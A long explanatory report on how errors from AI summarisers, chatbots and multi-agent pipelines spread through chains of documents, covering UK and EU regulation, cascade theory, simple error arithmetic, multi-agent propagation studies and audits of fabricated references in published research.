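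Two of the MHRA's examples show how much a tool's classification depends on its maker's claims. Both tools summarise consultations, and the MHRA calls them identical in function. Only one counts as a medical device, because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". Under ISO 26262, the two would get the same rating unless doctors checked them differently. One can defend the MHRA's distinction on that ground, since a doctor who has read the advertisement may trust the summary more and check it less. But a doctor in a hurry may check the other tool's summary just as little.

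The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, objects to the guidance for much the same reason. *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that these tools select what is important enough to include, and that when their summaries inform treatment they provide "decision support in all but name". The college also warns that the MHRA may treat similar products differently because of how companies market them. It called the guidance a departure from earlier NHS policy, whereas the law firm Mills & Reeve, in *AVT* (2026), says the MHRA only clarified its existing approach. Both can be right, because the 2025 requirement came from NHS England, not the MHRA.

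The change probably affects testing less than the college fears. Only makers of devices in Class IIa and above need a certificate from an outside body, so a Class I registration never meant that an independent expert had tested the summaries. Makers of exempt tools do, however, avoid the duty that device makers have to monitor their products after sale.

Much of that work now falls to hospitals. In a 2026 joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, NHS England and the MHRA ask hospital boards to train staff, consider automation bias, monitor risks and make incident reporting clear. Clinicians remain responsible for approving anything the tool writes before they rely on it for a patient's care. The health service is counting on clinicians to be good at what the engineers call detection, but the letter doesn't include data on how many errors they catch.

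Incident reports can't fill that gap yet. According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, the Health Service Journal reported that the MHRA had received only five reports about these tools in a year, about problems such as incorrect information and failures to save files. Experts told the journal that many providers did not know about the reporting system or were too busy to use it. HSSIB, England's patient-safety investigator, is investigating how the tools may contribute to harm in hospitals and expects to report in summer 2027 (*The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*).

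### Uses the maker did not plan

Regulators partly answer the objection that a maker can't know every use of its tool by holding makers responsible for the uses they could reasonably foresee. The European Commission treats high-risk uses as part of an AI system's intended purpose if the company presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or advertising encourage them. The MHRA likewise does not accept the statement "this product is not for diagnosis" from a maker that implies elsewhere that it is for diagnosis.

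Judging a tool by the decision it feeds works well for a company that sells summaries to hospitals, since it knows that doctors will use them to treat patients. It works less well for a general-purpose assistant whose maker promises it can handle any document. Under the Commission's draft, that maker must either accept the high-risk duties or clearly limit what it promises in all its materials.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that changes a tool's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's obligations. An employer that sets up an ordinary summariser to rank job applicants would therefore have to test and document the system as if it had built it. This puts the duty on the organisation that knows about the new use, but that organisation may be unable to inspect the model or stop the vendor from changing it.

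A tool's purpose can change without anyone deciding to change it. In *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England warns that clinicians can unintentionally write instructions that take a note-writing tool beyond its intended purpose. The tool might then comment on their performance or prompt them to take some action. NHS England requires suppliers to build in safeguards against this. The MHRA does not think misuse alone gives a product a new purpose, but it expects manufacturers to design against foreseeable misuse before relying on warnings.

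Car makers avoid much of this difficulty because the company that uses the tool does the rating. A vendor may rate a compiler in advance for an assumed use, but the car maker must confirm that its own project matches that use. A hospital could do the same with a summariser. The vendor might have measured how often the program misses an allergy when summarising a two-page referral letter, but the hospital would still have to measure this for a two-hundred-page file.

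## The case for judging the whole chain, and whether errors add up, cancel or grow

Suppose a hospital measures how often its summariser leaves out an allergy, and accepts the rate because pharmacists check every prescription against the original file. The hospital later buys a second tool that compiles allergy lists from the summaries, and the pharmacists start using those lists instead of the file. The summariser makes no more errors than before, and doctors use its summaries for the same decisions, but more of its omissions now reach patients. Repeating the original test would not reveal the problem. On the chain-based view, the risk comes from how the tools, documents and people are arranged, so the hospital has to assess the whole arrangement and reassess it whenever it changes.

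### Accidents in which the parts work

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), partly from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a lamp in the control room had gone out. The lamp was working correctly, but it showed only which signal the controls had sent to the valve, not the valve's position. This and other readings misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

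Perrow classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are linear if they follow a visible order, as on an assembly line, and complex if a failure in one part can affect others in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Coupling is tight if each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that people have no time to step in. Perrow argued that in systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling, small failures will sometimes combine into disasters however careful everyone is. Extra safety devices can make this worse because they add more interactions.

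By this standard, most chains of documents look fairly safe. A guideline committee works for months, and any member can check a reference. An AI agent that reads a referral and books the appointment within seconds leaves much less chance to catch an error. A group of researchers at Berkeley was more optimistic than Perrow about people. They studied organisations, such as air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers, that avoid catastrophe in conditions where his theory predicts it. Even if they are right, the safety comes from how the organisation works, which a test of the equipment alone would miss.

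Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Most likely, sensors in the legs gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, and the software registered this as a landing and shut off the engines too early. The software met its written requirements, but these did not mention the false signals, even though engineers knew the sensors could produce them. Leveson recommends that engineers write down the constraints that keep a system safe, and ask who enforces each one and with what information. In the hospital, one such constraint was that a pharmacist checked prescriptions against the original file, and this check was lost without anyone deciding to give it up.

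An arithmetic experiment shows the same effect with sums small enough to check by hand. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on answers assembled from the models' own answers to easier problems. To add 1160 and 2245, for example, one can add 11 to 22 and 60 to 45, then write the results side by side. Both sums, 33 and 105, are right, but the combined answer is 33105 instead of 3405. The fault is in the rule for joining the sums, so no test of the individual sums would find it.

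Errors in the parts mattered too. In a task about finding routes through connected rooms, Shin and colleagues started with one model that solved 79.9% of single rooms and another that solved 99.4%. After twelve rounds of training on assembled routes, the first model solved 19.4% of larger problems on average and the second solved 80.9%. The gap between them had grown from about 20 points to more than 60.

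### Errors that gain authority

Doctors applied similar ideas to their own work long before they had language models. The Robert Graham Center's *Toxic Cascades* (2000) argued that cascades of medical error "most likely exist in every health care setting", but that too little was known about where the lethal ones began.

In *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (2026), the legal scholar Eldar Haber describes a slower cascade than Perrow's. A lawyer puts a precedent invented by a chatbot in a brief, the firm saves the brief for reuse, a colleague copies the passage, and a judge repeats it. At each step the next reader has more reason to trust the precedent, since it comes from a colleague or a court instead of a chatbot. Nobody investigates because nothing visibly breaks down.

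Haber also argues that AI errors are more uniform than human ones. A single model can give the same invented case to lawyers at several firms, and the lawyers' agreement creates a "false aura of consensus". Haber cites a test on 576,000 samples of AI-written code, in which 43% of the software packages that models invented consistently reappeared when researchers repeated the query. Different models may agree less. For example, three chatbots each invented a different title for Adam Kalai's dissertation.

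The theory's weak point is its evidence, since most of the examples are errors that somebody caught. Haber concedes this and replies that uncaught errors don't appear in the record. That is true, but it would be just as true if there were hardly any uncaught errors. Haber describes a plausible mechanism and leaves the methods for measuring it to later research. One way to start is to count how many later documents repeat references known to be invented and how many drop them.

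Haber proposes to intervene at five stages in the life of an error:

- Prevention reduces errors in the tool itself, through better training data, retrieval from reliable sources and built-in fact-checking.
- Containment catches an error before anyone acts on it. A tool might warn a lawyer that the cases it lists may not exist, or refuse to export them until the lawyer confirms having checked.
- Control stops an error that has entered professional work from becoming authoritative. Courts could train clerks to recognise invented citations, and risky building designs could go to an outside reviewer.
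- Mitigation corrects decisions and records that an error has already affected. Legal citation services and medical record systems could mark known AI errors so that nobody builds on them.
- Resilience keeps the other measures up to date. Licensing boards would revise their guidance every two years, and a national clearinghouse would collect anonymous reports of errors, as aviation does.

These stages suit a chain because no single organisation controls all of them. A chatbot's maker can work on prevention but cannot correct a court's records. But the proposals are deliberately general and give a hospital or court little help deciding where to spend money. Containment may also be weaker than it sounds. Haber cites a study from the consultancy Accenture in which readers found only 54% of the omissions in AI-written text even when highlighting pointed to them, and checking for inaccuracies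 made the task take up to 61% longer.

### Ten components that are each 90% accurate

If a chain has ten components and each makes an error in 10% of cases, testing each component separately can't show how often the chain goes wrong, because that depends on whether the errors fall on the same cases.

If the errors overlap completely, all ten components fail on the same 10% of cases and the remaining 90% contain no error. If the errors are independent, the chance that every component is right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so 65% of cases contain at least one error. If the errors never overlap, every case contains exactly one, because ten times 10% is 100%. In general, for components with error rates p₁ to pₙ,

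largest pᵢ ≤ chance of at least one error ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

with the upper limit capped at 100%. An auditor who counted the errors would not notice the difference, since the average is one error per case in all three situations.

Overlap between errors helps when every step has to be right, but it hurts when the components are supposed to check each other. Suppose the ten components are instead ten sources, and a committee believes whatever at least six of them report.

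| How the errors fall | Cases with at least one error | Cases in which at least six of the ten are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| They overlap completely | 10% | 10% |
| They are independent | 65% | 0.015% |
| They never overlap | 100% | 0% |

Ten independent sources would mislead the committee in about one in 7,000 cases, but if they all made the same errors, they would mislead it as often as a single source does.

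This arithmetic leaves out correction. Let a be the chance that a step spoils a correct document, and c the chance that it repairs a faulty one. If w is the share of documents that are faulty before the step, the share afterwards is

w(1 − c) + (1 − w)a

Suppose all documents start without faults, and each step makes a fraction a of the sound documents faulty and repairs a fraction c of the faulty ones. Over many steps, the share of faulty documents settles at a/(a + c). If a is 10% and c is zero, 65% of documents are faulty after ten steps, and almost all eventually are. If c is 30%, the share never rises above 25%. Modest checking at every step can therefore keep a long chain usable.

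The chance of repair, c, depends on the kind of error. A careful reader may notice a date that contradicts the rest of a letter. But if a summary leaves out an allergy and everyone afterwards sees only the summary, c is close to zero however many people read it, because someone would have to go back to the file to find the omission.

### One source that looks like two

Suppose a committee wants to know whether a medicine causes a certain reaction, and starts with odds of 1 to 10 that it does. It then reads a report of the reaction. If such a report is ten times as likely to appear when the medicine causes the reaction as when it doesn't, the committee uses Bayes' rule to multiply its odds by ten, which makes them 1 to 1. A second, independent report multiplies them by ten again, to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

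If both reports copied the claim from one source, the second adds no evidence, because it would repeat the claim whether or not the claim was true. The odds stay at 1 to 1, or 50%, even with twenty more copies. If the committee issues a warning only above 75%, it will issue one when it mistakes the copies for independent reports but not when it recognises them as copies, so the shared-source error changes the decision.

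Even a suspicion of copying should considerably lower the committee's confidence. Suppose a report appears 50% of the time if the medicine causes the reaction and 5% of the time if it doesn't, which keeps the ratio at ten, and there is a 20% chance that the second report copied the first. Given the first report, the chance of seeing the second is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% if the medicine causes the reaction and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24% if it doesn't. The second report therefore multiplies the odds by only 2.5, and the committee ends at 2.5 to 1, or 71%, below its threshold.

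Two reports can share a source even if their writers have never read each other's work, because both writers may have asked the same AI model or used AI search tools that returned the same faulty page. The committee has to trace each report back to the patients or data behind it.

### A simulated clinic with a feedback loop

Errors can also multiply when the output of a late step returns to an earlier one. *Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026) simulates this in a primary-care practice that uses five AI tools, for scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referrals. The simulation runs 100 times with 1,000 artificial patients from Synthea, a program that generates realistic medical records. Its main measure, the cascade amplification factor, is 1 if the errors of the separate tools simply add up, below 1 if they partly cancel, and above 1 if they grow beyond their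 sum.

| Tools in use | Amplification factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and coding | 0.503 | 0.458–0.540 |
| All five, without feedback | 1.009 | 0.925–1.099 |
| All five, with referrals feeding back into scheduling | 2.245 | 2.032–2.486 |

The study had set 1.2 in advance as the level that would matter clinically, and the version with the loop far exceeds it. With the full set of tools, about 61% of the harm affected patients' care, mainly because patients missed interventions. For example, an unnecessary referral might take up an appointment, so another patient waits longer, gets worse and then needs an urgent referral. The paper describes the change in Perrow's terms, as a linear system becoming a complex one, and recommends governing the loop rather than the tool.

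The inputs include a 2% inflation in a standard measure of doctors' billed work, a shift of 8 percentage points towards more expensive types of visit and a 28% error rate in triage. They come from separate published sources, not from one clinic that ran all five tools together. The ranges in the table show variation within the simulation, so they could be just as narrow if the assumptions were wrong.

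A simpler calculation shows how much the strength of a loop can matter. If each error that goes round produces g new errors on average, one original error becomes 1 + g + g² + … errors in total, which equals 1/(1 − g) when g is below 1. Adding the loop in the simulation multiplied errors by roughly 2.2, which corresponds to a g of about 0.55. If g were 0.15, the total would rise by only 18%, and if it were 1 or more, the errors would keep growing. A loop can also remove errors, for example if a clerk sends doubtful referrals back to the doctor. The simulation is a good reason to look for loops, but only measurements in a real clinic could show whether a particular loop doubles the errors or barely changes them.

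The result for documentation and coding suggests that chains don't always make errors worse, because errors can cancel out. Whether this helps anyone depends on whether one looks at the total or at individual cases. If one patient's bill is £50 too high and another's is £50 too low, the clinic's income is correct but both bills are wrong.

### Chains that researchers have measured

*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors spread in a real chain of language models. The models sorted reviewers' comments on scientific papers by topic, then judged who was right when an author disputed a comment. Doctoral students checked 50 papers by hand. The later judgment was wrong for 31.41% of the text where the models had sorted the comments correctly, and for 47.45% where they had sorted them badly.

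An upstream error thus made a downstream error about one and a half times as likely. But only 15.73% of the wrongly judged text came from incorrectly sorted comments, because the models had sorted 89% of the text correctly. Some of that 15.73% would have been judged wrongly even with correct sorting. By the study's figures, perfect sorting would have lowered the overall error rate only from about 33.2% to 31.4%.

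The effect of upstream errors on the whole chain is the share of faulty inputs multiplied by the harm each one does, which here is 11% × 16 points, or about 1.8 points. If half the inputs had been faulty, the same penalty would have added 8 points. The 16-point figure may itself be too high because, as Deng and colleagues point out, some papers are harder to judge. The later judgments were entirely right for 48% of papers and entirely wrong for 18%, which suggests that errors tend to fall on the same difficult cases. For this chain, improving the final judgment would help far more than improving the sorting.

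Experiments on language-model agents that pass messages to each other give mixed results. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) plants an error in the first agent's instructions and counts how many other agents adopt it. In chain-shaped systems, the error spread step by step. In the paper's model, an agent becomes more likely to adopt the error when it receives it from several upstream agents, as a committee does when it mistakes copies of one report for independent reports.

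By contrast, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that later agents removed many unsupported claims. In chains of three agents, a score for such claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, though the revisions also lowered factual accuracy slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The two findings may well be compatible, because *From Spark to Fire* put its error in the instructions, which agents are trained to follow, whereas the agents in *Hallucination Cascade* were revising ordinary answers.

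An agent can pass on an error, correct it, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Earlier methods for estimating risk assumed that a doubtful upstream answer could only make the next agent less reliable. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, allow for all three outcomes. For an agent that hears from one other agent, they estimate the risk of error as

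r = σ(b + (1 − q)δ₀ + qδ₁)

Here b reflects evidence from the receiving agent alone, q is the estimated chance that the sender is wrong, and σ turns the total into a probability. δ₀ is the effect of the exchange if the sender is right, and δ₁ is its effect if the sender is wrong. A negative δ₁ means the receiver tends to correct the error.

The method improved detection of wrong final answers by about 0.05 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On medical exam questions with the smallest model, it did little better than guessing. It also needs the receiving agent's answer before it can estimate anything, so it can help a user choose which answers to check, but the user can't rely on it to approve a chain before it is used.

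Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, come closer to assessing a whole system in advance. They ran the same questions with and without a planted error, measured how much each agent's input and output changed, and combined these measurements along the workflow to predict the whole system's sensitivity to errors. In the simplest case, if one agent passes on 80% of a change and the next passes on 50%, then 40% reaches the end, and changes that arrive by separate routes add up. The predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured sensitivity of whole systems, compared with 0.47 for a model that predicted it directly.

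This partly supports testing tools one at a time. Separate tests can reveal a lot about a chain if they include faulty inputs and record what the tool does with them. Measuring a summariser's accuracy only on clean files would not be enough. But Yu and colleagues predict how much an answer changes, not how often a decision is wrong. They also studied only software, and a doctor may respond differently to a faulty summary on a quiet morning than at the end of a night shift.

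### Where the three views part

People who would judge AI tools by their task expect few errors in summaries or search results to matter, because most concern details that don't affect any decision. Those who would judge the tools by the decision they feed into reply that one missing allergy can be enough to cause harm. On the chain-based view, both may be right about different hospitals, because the share of errors that change a decision depends on what else the doctor reads. To settle this, researchers need to count the errors in real outputs and how many of them bear on a decision.

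The views also differ on whether people catch those errors. The task-based view depends on accountable professionals catching nearly all of them. If the chain-based view is right, even a second reader will help little when both readers rely on the same summary.

Even an error that nobody catches may leave the decision unchanged, because other evidence pointed the same way or the committee had already made up its mind. An invented reference in a government report is embarrassing, but it harmed a decision only if officials would have chosen differently without it. Sceptics can reasonably ask for such cases, though they are hard to establish because we lack records of what people would otherwise have done.

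The practical dispute is about what anyone can assess in advance. A maker can test a summariser before selling it, but a chain may not exist until a hospital connects the tools, and it changes whenever the hospital replaces one. The European Commission can treat several components as one system when their combined output influences a decision about an individual, but some chains have no provider, such as one that runs from a researcher's chatbot through a journal to a guideline committee. In such a chain, the committee may be the only body with both a reason to check the evidence and the power to reject it.

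## How common invented and wrong references are, and how many survive checking

A committee that checks its evidence needs to know how many errors to expect. Errors in references are the easiest to count, because a cited work either exists or doesn't, and large databases list most works that exist. In May 2026, two research teams published counts, each covering about 2.5 million papers. Both found that fabricated references had become much more common since people began using chatbots, but their rates for the same archive of medical papers differ by a factor of about twenty.

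### Two large counts

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references. These came from PubMed Central, a free archive of published medical and biological articles, and from three websites for preprints, which are papers that no journal has yet reviewed: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). A program extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large databases, finding a match for 95.1%. The team then used a language model to set aside non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles. That left 1.54% without a match, which the team looked up in Google Scholar.

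A reference whose title has no match may still be real, because the work might be an obscure book or the program might have misread the title. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't label any single reference as fake. The unmatched share was roughly level until late 2022, so they treat that level as the ordinary error rate and attribute the later rise to language models. By August 2025 the rise amounted to 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If those trends continued to December, the four collections took in 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references, which supports attributing the rise to language models.

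A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University used a stricter method, reported in a letter to *The Lancet*. The letter covered papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The team checked only references with an identifier, such as a DOI, the permanent code that many publishers give an article. They compared the title registered under the identifier with the title in the reference, and counted the reference as fabricated if the two differed and no database listed the cited title.

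Of the 97.1 million references, 4,046 references in 2,810 papers failed this test. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 by early 2026. Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but in one cancer-journal article, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated.

### Why the counts differ twentyfold

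At the end of 2025, Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They had checked 97.1 million references in 2.5 million papers, or about 38.8 per paper, so we can convert their figure into a share of references and compare it with Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%:

51.3 ÷ (10,000 × 38.8) ≈ 0.013%

0.27% ÷ 0.013% ≈ 20

A committee that reads 100 recent articles with about 50 references each would encounter about 14 fabricated references at the higher rate and fewer than one at the lower rate.

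References without identifiers could explain much of the gap. Topaz's team left these out, and they made up about 23% of the 126 million references in the papers the team studied. Fabricated references are probably concentrated in this group, because publishers often add identifiers by looking up each reference in a database, and a work that doesn't exist has no entry. For this to explain the whole gap, about 1.1% of the references without identifiers would have to be fabricated, which is quite possible.

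The two methods also tend to err in opposite directions. Topaz's team estimated that 91% of the references they flagged were fabricated, but as Practical Neurology points out, they did not estimate how many they missed. Zhao and colleagues assume that the ordinary error rate stayed constant after 2022. If authors began to cite more software and blog posts, or more articles too new for the databases, fabrication would not explain all of the rise. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless think their figure is too low, because their matching allows small differences in spelling. The true rate for PubMed Central probably lies between the two estimates, and both teams found a steep rise from mid-2024.

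### An audit that mostly counted its own mistakes

In January 2026 the information scientist H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to a source. After a reader's question prompted a recheck, İlter withdrew the figure that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The corrected rate is 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references out of 9,012.

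The first audit read the references from PDF files, where spaces between words often disappear. When the space between an identifier and the web address after it was lost, the program read both as one long identifier, failed to find it, and counted the reference as a phantom. It also mistook fragments of tables for references. Of the 939 phantoms, databases confirmed that 652 were real works, and none was a reference that İlter later judged fabricated. The program also extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

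This problem affects Zhao and colleagues' method less, because the baseline they subtract already includes steady extraction errors. İlter's corrected rate is still well below their 0.39% for arXiv, even though papers about language models should be among the worst affected. But 11 of İlter's 13 fabrications came from two papers. Without those two, the rate would be about 0.02%, and a different sample of 50 papers could easily have given a higher rate.

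Smaller audits with manual checks also found a rise in fabricated references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from language technology conferences and found fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) found that confirmed fabrications at a leading computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

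### What chatbots invent when asked for references

Chatbots themselves produce invented and wrong references at far higher rates. For *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), Seifi and Seyfi asked each of three chatbots in March 2026 for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries, strokes and similar conditions. They turned off web search and told the chatbots not to make anything up. Two specialists then looked up all 300 references without knowing which chatbot had written them. They found that 28.3% did not exist and that 55.0%, including those, had at least one error.

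DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 invented 27%, and Grok-4 invented 50%. This ranking is uncertain because each chatbot answered only ten questions. Grok-4, for example, made no errors on one topic and got every reference wrong on two others.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models, many of them small, in four fields. The share of references that could not be confirmed using three databases ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Haiku 3.5 had a lower rate, 48.8%, so newer models were not always better. In a check of 75 unconfirmed references, 8 were real, so the true rates of invented references are somewhat lower.

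Models invent more references when a subject is recent or little studied. In Naser's experiment, 74.1% of references were unconfirmed when the request was for recent work, compared with 55.0% for classic work. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression but 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which fewer researchers study. This supports the explanation that models invent references partly because obscure articles appear in few bibliographies. The pattern is also a problem for drug safety, because the first reports of a side effect are recent and few.

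Naser also found that when at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. Different models therefore don't often invent the same reference, which is some evidence that they won't all repeat the same falsehood. But works cited by several models are likely to be well known, so this check will do little to verify obscure ones.

Web search reduces the number of fabricated references but does not eliminate them. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) put 70 questions based on orthopaedic guidelines to ChatGPT-5 five times each, with search available. Of its 2,736 references, 7.13% did not exist or were missing from PubMed, and only 49.34% were correct in every detail. The researchers did not record when the chatbot actually searched, so the fabrication rate with search always on could be lower. In *Performance of 5 Large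 Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical tool built around retrieval, were real, while 13 of DeepSeek's 39 were fabricated.

AI tools can fabricate links too. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, between 3% and 13% of the web addresses that ten systems cited were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. With a tool that tested each link as they wrote, three newer models reduced their share of dead links to below 1%. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, had the same tool but kept proposing links it had already flagged.

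### Why published papers contain fewer

Most references in a published paper don't come from a chatbot, and authors remove some of the fabricated ones before they submit. The share of fabricated references in print is roughly the product of three numbers: the share of references that come from an AI tool, the share of those that the tool fabricates, and the share of fabricated references that nobody removes.

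A low rate of fabricated references in print doesn't show that people check carefully. If authors took 5% of their references from a chatbot without search, 28% of those did not exist, and authors missed 20% of the fabrications, then 0.28% of published references would be fabricated. That is close to Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central. The rate would also be 0.28% if authors took 10% of their references from a chatbot with search, 7% of those did not exist, and authors missed 40% of the fabrications, twice the share in the first case.

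### How many get past moderators and journals

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of two later checks more directly. The first is arXiv's moderation, which screens papers before the site posts them. In the 30,981 manuscripts that moderators rejected, the rate of fabricated references was 2.2% by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, but they do reject poor papers, which contain more fabricated references. Even so, 78.8% of the fabricated references passed moderation.

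The second check is journal review. The team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. This figure excludes fabricated references in papers that journals rejected, so journals may stop more of them than it suggests. A journal's impact only roughly predicts its rate of fabricated references. The rate was clearly higher in the lowest tenth of journals by impact and lower in the top tenth, but in between it varied from 0.11% to 0.24% without a clear pattern.

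In the formula for wrong decisions, these results imply a miss rate of roughly 80% for each check. That is poor, but neither check is mainly meant to find fabricated references, and a journal that looked up every title should catch many more. Publishers have also been slow to correct what they printed. They had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz's team did its audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

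Fabricated references become harder to spot once other people copy them. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that match no real publication. A careful author who looks up a fabricated title may therefore find it listed. The audits are vulnerable to the same shared-source error. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so a fabricated title copied often enough would pass.

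### What automatic checkers can find

Several free programs now look up every reference in a paper. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found 33 with problems, such as wrong authors, false identifiers or no trace of the work.

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
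|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it flagged half of the sound references. At these rates, if a journal ran it on 10,000 references, 27 of them fabricated, it would catch about 26 of the fabrications and wrongly flag about 5,000 other references. A journal could probably do better, because some false alarms came from errors in reading PDFs and the test was small. But even if the checker wrongly flagged only 1% of sound references, an editor would face about 100 false alarms along with the 26 real cases.

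Similarly, Sakai and colleagues' program flagged 2,950 papers, but only 295 of them contained a fabricated reference. Among papers with four or more flagged references, 77% contained a fabricated one, so an editor with little time might start with those. Checking only those papers, however, would miss the two-thirds of affected papers that had only one or two flagged references.

The databases also contain errors. Denny and colleagues inspected 828 references whose authors did not match the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the largest group, the printed reference was correct and the publisher's data was wrong.

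The hardest inventions to catch combine parts of real works, as nine of İlter's 13 fabrications did. One cited a real paper on a method called Self-Refine with the correct arXiv identifier but a changed title and invented authors. A program that only tests whether the identifier leads to the right paper would approve this reference. Comparing authors' names flagged only two of the nine, mainly because the altered titles often no longer led to the real work.

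A simpler program that tests only whether an identifier works would miss far more. Of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to fabricated references in Linardon and colleagues' experiment, 21 worked but led to unrelated articles. A useful checker has to compare the cited details with the record it finds, and İlter recommends that it also separate "not found" from "not checked". Otherwise, an honest author may be accused of inventing a reference because a database failed to respond.

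### Real works that do not support the claim

No program of this kind can tell whether a real article supports the sentence that cites it. Unsupported citations were common long before chatbots. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) combined 28 studies that compared claims in medical articles with the cited sources. They estimated that 25.4% of citations misrepresented the source in some way and 11.9% did so seriously. The estimates varied widely, but even the lowest was 6.7%.

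We should therefore expect an article with 50 references to contain at least three citations that misrepresent their source, and perhaps a dozen. At Zhao and colleagues' rate, there would be about one fabricated reference for every seven such articles. A committee that checks only whether references exist would miss most of the faulty citations.

Chatbots fabricate references far more often than people do, which weakens the argument that people search and summarise badly too. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* quotes an old warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources are "occasionally even imaginary". But Topaz's team found only about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023, when most published papers had probably been written without chatbots. That is roughly one in every 97,000 references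 checked, compared with more than one in four from the chatbots in the neurocritical-care test.

The comparison is much closer for unsupported citations. The two research agents in *Cited but Not Verified* did about as well as human authors when the agents made few searches, and much worse when they made many. These figures are only roughly comparable, because a language model graded the agents' citations while people checked the citations in the older studies. The figures also don't show how the error rate changes after an author edits the text. Researchers could find out by checking a sample of citations against their sources by hand, in articles from before 2022 and from this year, and comparing the error rates.

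### Whether they reach reviews and guidelines

Fabricated references matter most to patients if they reach systematic reviews and the guidelines that doctors follow. In *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz told CBS News that fake references in the literature "will end up in those guidelines". His co-author Laura-Maria Peltonen was more cautious, saying in the University of Eastern Finland's announcement of the audit that errors can reach patient care if fabricated references enter the evidence base.

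Good evidence supports the first part of this route. Topaz's team found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 in other papers, and readers often use reviews in place of the original studies. Topaz also told Columbia Nursing that some of the fake citations in one paper already "appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care". He did not say how many or name the reviews. False citations have reached court filings and government reports, but neither Topaz nor Peltonen pointed to a guideline recommendation that was based on a fabricated reference, so that part of the route remains a fear.

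Fabricated references may rarely survive in systematic reviews. Many of these reviews combine the numerical results of the studies they include, so the reviewers have to open each study and copy out its data. They can't do this for a study that doesn't exist, unless they use an AI tool to extract the data and it fabricates those too. A fabricated reference is more likely to survive in a review's introduction, where it does little harm, or in a review that only describes the literature in words. Guidelines that rely on expert consensus may be more vulnerable to fabricated references, especially on rare side effects, where a handful of reports can determine the conclusion.

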